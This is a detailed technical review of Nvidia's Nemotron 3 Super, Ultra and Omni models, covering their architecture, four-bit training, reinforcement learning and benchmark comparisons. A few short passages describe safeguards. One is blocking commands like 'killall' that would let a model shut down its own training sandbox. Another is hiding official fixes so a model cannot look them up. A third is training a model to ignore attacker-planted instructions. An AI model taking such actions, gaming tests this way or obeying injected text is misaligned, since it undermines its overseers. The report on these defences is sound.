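In April 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which adds images, video and sound to Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes how one encoder turns pictures into tokens and another turns each second of audio into 12.5 tokens, which the language model reads along with text. For video, the model merges every two frames and can then drop the parts of the picture that barely change. This reduces a 512-frame clip from about 141,000 tokens to 42,000 and lowers accuracy by about half a point. Omni did better than Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on long documents with charts and tables (57.5% against 49.5%) and at operating a computer through its screen (47.4% against 29.0%), but worse on university-level questions with images (70.8% against 75.6%). Adding the new kinds of input made the model somewhat worse at text, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 89.1% to 82.1%. Nvidia advertises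 nine times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni on long videos, measured on a B200 processor at 50 tokens per second for each user. In that test Omni ran in four-bit precision and dropped half of its video tokens, while Qwen3-Omni ran in eight-bit precision, so the design of the language model accounts for only part of the gain.

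## Nemotron 3 Super, trained in four-bit numbers

Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia released on 11 March 2026, has the same basic design as Nano and is about four times the size. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it has 120.6 billion parameters and uses 12.7 billion for each token. The download contains 123.6 billion, and the extra three billion match the size of a built-in part that drafts tokens ahead of the main model. Raschka counts 40 Mamba-2 layers, 40 mixture-of-experts layers and 8 attention layers, 88 in all. The attention layers add 8,192 bytes per token to the KV cache in 16-bit precision, only a third more than Nano's.

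Nvidia pretrained Super on 25 trillion tokens, as many as Nano, but made three changes to use computation more efficiently. A new expert layer called LatentMoE holds more experts for about the same amount of computation. Multi-token prediction lets the model produce several tokens per step. Nvidia also did most of the pretraining arithmetic in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format.

### LatentMoE

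A processor has to read an expert's parameters from memory before it can compute with them. An ordinary expert at Super's width would have two matrices of 4,096 × 2,688 numbers, or 22 million parameters, which take up 11 megabytes at four bits each. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, reads 8 terabytes per second. It needs 1.4 microseconds to read this expert but only 0.0044 microseconds to apply it to one token, so reading takes longer than computing unless about 300 tokens need the same expert at once. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts this threshold at 1,418 tokens for a Qwen model, which looks too high because its formula counts a whole byte for each four-bit number. Still, a service that answers a few people quickly may not have even 300 tokens for the same expert at once.

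In a busy service, the bottleneck is instead traffic between processors. A large model's experts are spread across many processors, so each token's representation has to be sent to the ones that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back. Elango and colleagues estimate that for the Qwen model on 64 processors, this takes nine times as long as the computation. They count only one of the three matrices in each Qwen expert, so the ratio is probably closer to three, but traffic would still take longer than computation.

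Both costs grow with the width of the token's representation. LatentMoE therefore compresses it first, and otherwise works much like Nano's expert layers:

1. A learned matrix W↓ compresses the token's 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
2. The router, which still works from all 4,096 numbers, picks 22 of 512 experts.
3. Each of these experts processes the 1,024 numbers.
4. A second matrix W↑ expands the weighted sum of their outputs to 4,096 numbers.

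As a formula, the output is W↑ · Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(W↓x) + S(x), where pᵢ is the weight of expert Eᵢ and S is the shared expert, which still works at full width. Each of the small experts has a quarter of the usual parameters, so a layer can hold four times as many:

| Per layer | Ordinary design | LatentMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in one expert | 22.0 million | 5.5 million |
| Experts to choose from | 128 | 512 |
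| Parameters in all of them | 2.82 billion | 2.82 billion |
| Active experts | 6 | 22 |
| Parameters in the active experts | 132 million | 121 million |
| Numbers sent to experts per token | 24,576 | 22,528 |
| Neurons in the active experts | 16,128 | 59,136 |

Quadrupling the six active experts would give 24, but Nvidia uses 22, which leaves room for the 8.4 million parameters in the two added matrices. Each token passes through 3.7 times as many neurons for roughly the same reading, traffic and computation. The number of possible combinations of experts rises from 5.4 billion to about 2 × 10³⁸.

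Elango and colleagues tested this on hybrid models with about 73 billion parameters, each trained on one trillion tokens. They also tried a cheaper version with 512 small experts but only 6 active (scores in per cent):

| Test | Ordinary, 6 of 128 | LatentMoE, 22 of 512 | LatentMoE, 6 of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 8.1 billion | 8.0 billion | 5.9 billion |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.30 | 52.87 | 51.29 |
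| MMLU | 70.10 | 72.11 | 71.34 |
| Code | 51.95 | 55.14 | 53.13 |
| Maths | 78.32 | 80.19 | 77.01 |
| Common sense | 81.73 | 82.10 | 80.78 |

The 22-expert version won every comparison, even though the team had tuned the settings for the ordinary design. The version that used less compute kept about two thirds of the gain on MMLU-Pro, so a wider choice of experts seems to matter more on that test than using more of them at once. It scored below the ordinary design in maths and common sense. In smaller experiments, the team could compress the representation by at most four times without harm, and only if the number of experts grew to match.

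The LatentMoE model runs at almost the same speed as the ordinary one. On two H100s, it generated 12% fewer tokens per second for a single user, and with 4 to 128 users it ranged from 4% faster to 6% slower. Elango and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model with a trillion parameters would have to grow by 35% to match a LatentMoE version, which would make it 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. This estimate relies on a simulator and on a curve through the MMLU scores of six much smaller Qwen models, so it is far weaker evidence than the results from the trained models.

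### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, and each run has to read the active parameters from memory again. But it can check several given tokens in a single run, just as it processes a whole prompt at once. Speculative decoding makes use of this:

1. A small predictor drafts the next few tokens.
2. The main model processes the whole draft in one run and works out what it would have written at each position.
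3. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that the main model rejects, and replaces that token with the main model's choice.

Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at" and the draft is "nine in the morning from". The main model would also write "nine in the", but would then write "evening". The software keeps the first three drafted words, adds "evening" and drops the rest, so one run of the main model produces four words. A bad draft wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse, because the software keeps only the drafted tokens that the main model would accept.

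The predictor can be a separate small model, but Super has one built in. During pretraining, Super learned to predict the token after the next one as well as the next. This multi-token prediction (MTP) also improves the main model a little. In a trial reported in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, it raised scores on seven tests by 1.6 percentage points on average. (Nvidia's figure of 2.4% is the relative increase.)

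Standard MTP has a separate prediction head for each position ahead, so two heads can draft only two tokens. Running one head repeatedly on its own output produces longer drafts, but the head was trained only on the main model's internal representations, and its predictions get worse the further ahead it goes. Nvidia trained two prediction layers for different positions and made them share parameters. This gives a single head trained to predict at more than one distance, so its accuracy drops less in long drafts.

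On SPEED-Bench, a test of speculative decoding, Super accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per step from seven-token drafts, compared with 3.33 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. Super's largest lead over Qwen3-Next was in role-play (2.82 against 2.17), but Qwen3-Next did better in maths and in code (4.32 against 3.78).

This makes Super less than 3.45 times faster, because drafting also takes time and checking seven tokens can require the processor to read up to 154 experts per layer instead of 22. The best draft length therefore depends on the task and the load. Marie (2026), in *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?*, found that drafts of five tokens, the length Nvidia recommends, were faster than drafts of three.

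### How NVFP4 works

NVFP4's four-bit numbers can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so the format uses scale factors, as Nvidia's eight-bit training does. Each block of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. The whole matrix also shares a 32-bit scale factor.

If the largest number in a block is 0.90, dividing by a scale of 0.15 turns it into 6, the format's maximum. The block then changes like this (leaving aside the small error from storing the scale itself in eight bits):

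| Original | Divided by 0.15 | Rounded | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 4.67 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.45 |
| −0.22 | −1.47 | −1.5 | −0.225 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

One large number can make the other numbers in its block much less accurate. If this block also contained a 9, the scale would be 1.5, and both 0.70 and 0.40 would be rounded to 0.75. With smaller blocks, each large number affects fewer others. MXFP4, the four-bit format of GPT-OSS, has blocks of 32, and its scales can only be powers of two. In a trial described in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an 8B model needed 36% more training tokens with MXFP4 to reach the same loss as with NVFP4.

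Rounding this coarse would make training unstable without some precautions. Nvidia's recipe has four:

- Random rounding of gradients. A gradient of 2.67 becomes 3 with a probability of 67% and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out. Ordinary rounding would push every such gradient in the same direction.
- Spreading out large values. Before computing the parameters' gradients, the software applies a Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in each group of 16. In a group of four, it would turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). It transforms both inputs of a multiplication in the same way, so the effect cancels out in the result.
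- Square blocks for parameters. Training uses each matrix by rows in the forward pass and by columns in the backward pass. With one scale for each 16 × 16 square, the rounded parameters are the same in both.
- Higher precision for sensitive layers. In Super, the last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the prediction head, the LatentMoE compression matrices and the embeddings stay in 16 bits. The matrices at the end of each Mamba layer use eight, because up to 40% of their values became zero in four-bit tests on Nano.

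When Nvidia left any one of these out of a 12B model's training, the model's loss got worse. "Trained in four bits" is still a fair description of Super, since most of its parameters are in the experts and most of the experts' arithmetic used NVFP4. The recipe also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters so tiny updates can add up.

### How much accuracy four-bit training costs

A GB200 does four-bit arithmetic twice as fast as eight-bit, and the newer GB300 does it three times as fast. Four-bit numbers also take up about half the memory of eight-bit ones.

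Nvidia's longest direct comparison of four-bit and eight-bit training used the 12B design behind Nano 2 and 10 trillion tokens. The four-bit version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro and the eight-bit version 62.62%. On code, the four-bit version scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia attributed to noise in the tests. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the eight-bit version's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. This experiment only simulated four-bit arithmetic, whereas Super's training used real four-bit operations on Blackwell processors.

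*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* compares NVFP4 with 16-bit training for mixture-of-experts models. With NVFP4, the loss was less than 1% higher for Nano's design and less than 0.6% higher for a larger model with 8 billion active parameters. The larger model scored about the same on benchmarks in both formats. Nvidia infers that the gap shrinks as models grow. Other research supports this, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

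Outside tests on smaller models agree fairly well with Nvidia's. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7B, measured a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and reduced it to 0.59% with a modified one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. Nvidia reports no 16-bit version of Super, so the exact effect of four-bit training at that size is unknown.

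### Gradients that turned into zeros

During pretraining, Nvidia noticed that more and more parameters had a gradient of exactly zero, which gave the training step no basis for changing them. By the end, they made up 7% of all parameters. Many were in the experts, in neurons whose incoming and outgoing parameters had both shrunk towards zero.

To find the cause, Nvidia trained Nano's design on a trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in 16 bits. The NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients as the 16-bit one. When Nvidia switched a half-trained NVFP4 model to 16 bits, the number fell to normal. The 16-bit model had many gradients below 10⁻¹², which NVFP4 rounded to zero.

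As in the rounding example above, a fading neuron's outgoing parameter of 0.03 becomes zero if it shares a block with one of 0.90. The error signal sent back through it to the neuron's incoming parameters is then also zero, so they stop learning. Later in training, the incoming parameters also round to zero, the neuron produces no output, and its outgoing parameters stop learning too. Square blocks make this more likely because each one mixes parameters from strong and weak neurons.

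The 16-bit Nano developed a similar pattern of fading, but much later, so four-bit training seems to speed up something that happens in these models anyway. Nvidia gives both 10 trillion and 25 trillion tokens as the point at which Nano had as many zero gradients as the NVFP4 model had after one trillion.

Nvidia checked whether the zeros did any harm by switching a copy of Super to eight bits after 19 trillion tokens and training it for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia sensibly finished the run in NVFP4. But neurons that had been fading for trillions of tokens may not recover within 1.6 trillion, so the test doesn't settle whether training in higher precision from the start would have produced a better model.

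### The four-bit version for users

Nvidia did Super's post-training in 16 bits, then converted the finished model to NVFP4 for download. The conversion took less than two hours on eight B200 processors. Software estimated how sensitive each part of the model was to rounding and assigned it four, eight or 16 bits, with an average budget of 4.75 bits. Nearly all the experts ended up in four bits. The download shrank from 247 to 80 gigabytes, by Marie's figures. The converted model kept a median of 99.8% of the original's accuracy. The largest drop in Nvidia's results, from 55.2% to 52.8%, was on a test of long conversations with several instructions.

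When Nvidia stored the Mamba layers' running state in 16 bits instead of 32, an early version of Super was just as accurate on programming problems but wrote 37% more tokens to solve them.

The cause seems to be that rounding errors in the state accumulate. If eₜ is the error at step t and aₜ the share of the old state that the layer keeps, the total error is

eₜ + aₜ eₜ₋₁ + aₜ aₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₂ + …

If a is always 0.999 and each rounding adds 0.0001 in the same direction, the total error approaches 0.0001 / (1 − 0.999) = 0.1, a thousand times the single error. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.002. Nvidia therefore rounded the state at random, as it had with the gradients, and the answers went back to their normal length. Accuracy alone is a poor test of a compressed model, since without this fix a user would have paid for over a third more tokens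 without seeing any change in the scores.

### Post-training for agents

Nvidia gave agent work a much larger share of the fine-tuning data than it had for Nano. It used 279,116 examples of customer-service conversations in which an assistant uses software, drawn from 838 fields, compared with 15,588 from 5 fields for Nano. Another 1.5 million examples covered general tool use. To create examples of web search, a program followed four to eight random links through Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a language model turned the path into a question that hid the intermediate steps. MiniMax-M2, a Chinese open-weight model, then solved the questions with an average of 12 tool calls each, and Nvidia trained Super on the recorded solutions.

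The long reasoning in such data made Super markedly worse at giving short answers to long inputs. Fine-tuning normally averages the loss over all tokens, so long answers dominate. If one answer has 9,900 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, the combined loss is (4,950 + 200) / 10,000 = 0.515, and the short answer contributes only 4% of it. Nvidia restored the lost ability by adding a second stage that averages the loss first within each conversation and then across conversations. In the example, this gives (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, with 80% from the short answer.

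Nvidia then trained the model with reinforcement learning in 21 environments at once. As with Nano, training on one environment alone badly damaged other skills. Repairing real software got a separate stage because each attempt took so long that it would have delayed the rest of the training. In that stage, the model worked on a copy of a project and earned a reward if its repair passed the project's tests. These copies ran on the same machines as the training software, so the model could have shut down its own training by running a command such as "killall". Nvidia blocked such commands and had the system suggest safer ones.

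For other long tasks Nvidia used PivotRL, which reuses recordings of successful work. If a recording has 40 turns and Super already handles 35 of them reliably, training concentrates on the other five. Super tries each of those turns separately and earns a reward if its action is similar enough to the recorded one, so Nvidia doesn't have to rerun the whole task. Nvidia found this much more efficient but gives no figures.

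All of Super's reinforcement learning was asynchronous, unlike Nano's. The copy of the model that generated answers could be at most one update behind the copy being trained, and it could receive new parameters in the middle of an answer. After a final stage with a reward model for chat, Nvidia retrained the drafting head on Super's new answers, because the main model had changed and the head no longer matched it. Super also has a new low-effort setting for shorter reasoning, in addition to the normal setting and the option to turn reasoning off.

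### Accuracy

Nvidia compared Super with two open-weight models of about the same total size (in per cent, with reasoning on):

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 93.7 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.2 | 78.9 | 88.0 |
| SWE-Bench (repairing real software) | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
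| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
| TauBench V2 (customer service with tools) | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 73.9 | 75.2 | 90.3 |
| AA-LCR (several long documents) | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER, one million tokens | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions in many languages) | 79.4 | 85.1 | 76.6 |

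Super clearly beat GPT-OSS at software repair and command-line work but was clearly worse in chat. Qwen beat Super on most tests, including all the agent tasks in the table, so Nvidia's phrase "comparable accuracy" is generous. In Nvidia's own results, Super scored below Qwen on both multilingual tests and below GPT-OSS in translation, though Nvidia describes it as equal to or better than its rivals on both tests.

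Super's improvement over Nano is clearer. Scores rose from 38.8% to 60.5% on software repair, and from 35.9% to 58.3% on questions about several long documents, Nano's weak point. To extend Super's context, Nvidia trained it on sequences of one million tokens, twice the length it used for Nano.

Some of the pretraining data make the base model's reported scores on HumanEval and MMLU harder to interpret. Nvidia generated about 15 million Python problems from 91 programming concepts it had extracted from HumanEval, and 3.5 million multiple-choice questions modelled on MMLU's training material. Training on these problems and questions prepares the model for those two tests in particular, though it isn't the same as training on the test questions.

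### How much of the speed comes from the design

Nvidia advertises up to 2.2 times the throughput of GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times that of Qwen3.5-122B. Nvidia measured both on B200 processors with 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, and its chart includes a 16-bit version of Super:

| Model | Number format | Relative throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVFP4 | 2.2 |
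| GPT-OSS-120B | MXFP4, with eight-bit activations | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 16-bit | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16-bit | 0.3 |

The 7.5-fold speedup compares a four-bit Super with a 16-bit Qwen. Raschka points out that Super is only about twice as fast when both run in 16 bits. The remaining factor of about 3.7 comes from running Super in four bits, and users can convert Qwen to four bits too.

A factor of two is still a good result, because Qwen3.5-122B is also a hybrid. Only 12 of its 48 layers use full attention, so having few attention layers helps Super less here than it helped Nano against an older Qwen Transformer. The factor of 2.2 over GPT-OSS is a fairer comparison, since both models have four-bit parameters. Super also uses more than twice as many active parameters as GPT-OSS, so its lead can't come from doing less computation per token. However, answers of 64,000 tokens suit a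 hybrid.

Super's speed advantage mostly disappeared with long inputs and short answers. Artificial Analysis ran its own test on B200s with 50,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and no drafting. Super was 11% faster per processor than GPT-OSS and about 1.7 times as fast as Qwen. But Qwen again ran in 16 bits and Super in four, so a four-bit Qwen might have matched or beaten it on that workload.

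The benefit of four-bit numbers also varies. The cloud company Lambda tested Super on two B200s with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It measured 2,057 tokens per second for the NVFP4 version and 1,847 for the eight-bit version, a gain of 11%. The four-bit version reached 1,517 tokens per second on a single processor, so for many companies the main benefit may be needing fewer processors.

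Marie tested Super and Qwen3.5-122B on B200s with both in NVFP4. Their average accuracy was similar, but Super generated tokens significantly faster and needed fewer of them to reach a given accuracy. With reasoning off, Qwen was much better. A volunteer, rather than Alibaba, had converted Qwen to NVFP4, and Marie couldn't get drafting to work with it, so the test probably overstates Super's lead. It still supports Nvidia's basic claim that the design is faster for long reasoning.

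Super scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, 12 points above Nano and between GPT-OSS-120B (33) and Qwen3.5-122B (42). It generated 110 million tokens to complete the tests, about 20% fewer than Nano but around 40% more than GPT-OSS at its high reasoning setting. If Super generates 40% more tokens than GPT-OSS for the same work, it takes about 26% longer when it runs 11% faster, but finishes in 64% of the time when it runs 2.2 times as fast. Whether Super saves time over GPT-OSS therefore depends on the length of the inputs and answers.

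Hosting companies ran Super at about 442 tokens per second, compared with 278 for GPT-OSS, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. But Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* lists a median wait of 8.6 seconds before the actual answer starts, compared with 4.5 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. It lists prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since Super's launch, so the launch score of 36 no longer shows how Super compares with current models. Super scores 12.8 on version 4.3, according to the hosting company Doubleword.

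## Nemotron 3 Ultra and the 3.5 models

Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Ultra for the hardest calls that an agent makes to a model. In its launch post, Nvidia gives examples such as keeping to one software design over many coding sessions, reconciling contradictory evidence from hundreds of sources, and checking a chip design against thousands of constraints. Ultra came out on 4 June 2026 with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. (The download has 560.5 billion, apparently because it includes a drafting head like Super's.)

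*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger version of Super's design. Ultra has 108 layers, represents each token with 8,192 numbers and, like Super, uses 22 of 512 experts per token in each expert layer. The published dimensions and memory figures are consistent with 48 Mamba-2 layers, 48 expert layers and 12 attention layers. With that layout and eight-bit keys and values, the KV cache would grow by 6,144 bytes per token, or about 6 gigabytes for a million tokens. The Mamba layers' state would take up about 400 megabytes per conversation in 32-bit precision, which is more than the KV cache would take up for a text shorter than about 64,000 tokens. Nvidia therefore stores the state in 16 bits with random rounding, as it did for Super. The four-bit version of Ultra runs on four B200 processors or eight H100s.

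### Two divergences in pretraining

Nvidia pretrained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, five trillion fewer than Nano or Super. It had planned a longer run, but training diverged twice. Both times, the model's prediction error began to rise instead of slowly falling, while the gradients grew.

Nvidia traced the divergence at about 8 trillion tokens to a change meant to speed up training. It had started adding up the output layer's gradients in a 16-bit format (BF16) instead of 32 bits. Ultra uses this layer for both ordinary prediction and drafting, but each of the two drafting blocks counts for only 5% as much as ordinary prediction in the loss, so their contributions were too small for BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 values are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again, no matter how many times it is repeated. The loss of the block that drafts furthest ahead began to spike before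 the main loss did, which fits this explanation. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and to 32-bit sums, and training was stable again.

The divergence at about 16 trillion tokens has no known cause. NVFP4 could have been the cause, so Nvidia took a copy of the model at 16 trillion tokens, switched all its arithmetic to 16 bits and continued training. The loss still rose in much the same way. The 16-bit copy's loss was about 0.25% lower than the four-bit model's at first, but only 0.03% lower after 74 billion tokens. When Nvidia made the same switch at 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the 16-bit copies' losses stayed about a third of a percent lower, so four-bit training at this size normally seems to raise the loss by about that much.

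Nvidia doesn't explain why the switch failed to help. Rounding may have had nothing to do with the problem, or four-bit training may have already brought the parameters into an unstable state, where more precise arithmetic would only compute the same harmful updates more accurately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the copy had already trained for 16 trillion tokens in four bits. A 16-bit run from 5 trillion tokens to 16 trillion could have done so, but it would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

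Signs of trouble appeared well before 16 trillion tokens. Each layer adds its output to a token's representation, and in Nano and Super the size of that representation in the early layers rose, fell and then settled. In Ultra it began rising again at around 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion. The router also distributed tokens less evenly in the first expert layer. The busiest expert's load rose from 4.8 times its fair share early in training to about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. A fair share is 22/512, or 4.3%, so that expert was then processing about half of all tokens. The typical layer stayed well balanced throughout. Nvidia treats both patterns as possible symptoms, since neither explains what started the problem.

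Nvidia avoided the divergence by lowering the learning rate early. It went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and tried reducing the rate over either the next 5 trillion tokens or the next 10 trillion. Both schedules worked. Nvidia chose the shorter one, which ended the run at 20 trillion tokens, and used its best data for this last part. Lowering the learning rate can keep an unstable model from getting worse without removing the cause of the instability.

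Nvidia calls the run the largest demonstration yet of "stable and accurate NVFP4 training". The loss figures support "accurate", but the run diverged twice, so "stable" is generous. Still, neither divergence is good evidence against NVFP4. The one at 8 trillion tokens came from 16-bit sums, and the later one continued without four-bit arithmetic.

Despite the shorter run, the base model scored 79.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 69.2% for the best of four other open base models, and 50.0% on GPQA, compared with 43.4%. Nvidia's pretraining data included synthetic questions modelled on the training sections of many public benchmarks. When Nvidia added such questions to another Nemotron model's training, its GPQA score rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, a larger gain than Ultra's lead on that test. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by only 1.8 points, so Ultra's lead there is more convincing.

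### Distillation from many teachers

For Nano and Super, Nvidia had put tasks from every reinforcement learning environment into each batch. Ultra used more environments, so each one had only a few tasks in a batch, and balancing them became harder. The rewards are also sparse. If an agent fails after a hundred steps, the reward reflects the failure of the whole attempt but doesn't identify which step caused the failure.

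Nvidia kept the mixed training as a foundation and added multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which specialist models correct the main model's own answers. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team had used a similar stage earlier in the year. For Ultra, it works like this:

1. Prepare the student with supervised fine-tuning and mixed reinforcement learning.
2. Train more than ten specialist teachers, each with its own recipe, for fields such as software repair, web search, office work, customer service, maths and science, and chat. The software teacher practised on real projects from which Nvidia had deleted all later changes, so that it couldn't look up the official repair. The safety teacher learned to ignore instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.
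3. Briefly fine-tune the student on examples from the teachers' training data, so that it approaches tasks in a similar way.
4. Have the student write one answer to each of 1,024 prompts.
5. Send each answer to the teacher for its field. The teacher doesn't write an answer itself. It reads the student's and computes how probable it would have found each token.
6. Make the tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does more likely, and the others less likely.
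7. After many such batches, train new teachers from the improved student, keep some of the old ones, and run the distillation once more.

In fields without a specialist, a frozen copy of the student from before the distillation acts as the teacher.

The student maximises

J = Σᵢ λᵢ · E[ Σₜ ( log pᵢ(yₜ | sₜ) − log q(yₜ | sₜ) ) ],

where i is the field, λᵢ its weight, yₜ the token at position t, and sₜ the prompt and answer up to that point. The teacher for field i gives the token a probability of pᵢ, and the student gives it q. E is the average over the field's prompts and the student's answers to them.

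The difference between the two logarithms is the token's advantage, which replaces the single advantage that GRPO gives to a whole answer. For example, a software agent might be choosing its next action, with each action treated as one token. If the student chooses "test", which it gives a probability of 20% and the teacher gives 60%, the advantage is log (0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If it chooses "submit", which it gives 50% and the teacher gives 5%, the advantage is log (0.05/0.5) = −2.30. The advantage is zero when the two probabilities are equal, so the correction is strongest at the steps where the teacher would have acted differently.

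This advantage, averaged over the tokens the student might write, is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. Minitron's distillation used the divergence in the other direction, on existing text. Ultra learns from its own answers, so the teachers correct mistakes it actually makes. Nvidia also tried comparing the two models' probabilities for many candidate tokens at each position, as Minitron does, but this gave worse results on command-line tasks. This may be because a teacher's full list of probabilities is unreliable in situations the teacher would never have got into itself.

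### What the student learned

These are Ultra's scores before and after the distillation, with those of the specialist for each test (in per cent):

| Test | After mixed reinforcement learning | After distillation | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
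| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Ultra made large gains in agent tasks and in stating when it could not answer a question. It also outperformed its teacher model on command-line tasks, mainly in data science, where Nvidia suspects that training on office work helped.

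On Humanity's Last Exam, Ultra closed only 17% of the gap to its reasoning teacher. The teacher had been trained on a large collection of solutions by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the student had not. Because the teacher only evaluates what the student writes, it cannot reinforce the right kind of argument if the student never begins one.

Without the brief fine-tuning in step 3, Ultra scored 35.3% on GDPVal instead of 46.7%, and 33.0% on BrowseComp instead of 44.4%. Nvidia gives no scores for the fine-tuning alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the distillation. Nvidia also doesn't compare MOPD with using the same amount of computation for more mixed reinforcement learning. The results show that the whole recipe works, but the case for preferring it to one long reinforcement learning run depends mostly on the argument about diluted and sparse rewards.

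As with Super, Nvidia retrained the drafting head at the end. Ultra also has a medium-effort setting, which uses about 40% as many tokens as full reasoning and lowers accuracy by about 7%.

### Accuracy against other open models

Nvidia's main comparison is with three large Chinese open-weight models (in per cent):

| Test | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 397B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
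| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| GDPVal (office work) | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 70.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| PinchBench (general agent tasks) | 90.0 | 81.2 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | 44.4 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 40.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 87.0 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
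| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.7 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| AA-LCR (several long documents) | 65.4 | 66.9 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 78.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions in many languages) | 83.0 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |

Nvidia says Ultra is on par with these models. That is fair for Qwen3.5, but Kimi beat Ultra on most of the tests, sometimes by a wide margin. Small differences mean little. For example, Ultra's own SWE-Bench Verified score is 70.7% in this comparison and 71.9% on the model card from Nvidia (2026).

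PinchBench deserves more weight than the other agent tests because Nvidia did not use it during development and ran it only once, on the finished model. Nvidia did the same with ProfBench, a test of professional research, on which Ultra tied with Kimi at 56.0%. These two results make it less likely that Nvidia merely tuned Ultra to the benchmarks it tracked during development.

Ultra's best result is its low rate of made-up answers. AA-Omniscience asks difficult factual questions, and the score in the table is how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Ultra answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 35.9%, but the scores imply that Ultra gave a wrong answer to about 16% of all questions and Qwen to about 59%. Ultra scored just 4.8% on this measure after supervised fine-tuning, so the ability came almost entirely from reinforcement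 learning and distillation.

With much more computation, Ultra could also write competition-level proofs. Nvidia had it make 128 attempts at each problem, check them and refine the best. Human graders gave the proofs 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 116 of 120 on that year's Putnam competition.

### Where the speed advantage comes from

Nvidia advertises that Ultra has 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, with 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens. All four models ran in NVFP4 on GB200 processors, so the comparison doesn't have the main problem with Super's advertised lead over a 16-bit Qwen. But Ultra ran on Nvidia's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, while the other models ran on vLLM. For Nano, Nvidia had tried both programs with every model and used the faster one. Better software probably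 can't account for a factor of five, but it could explain a good part of the 1.6-fold lead over Qwen3.5.

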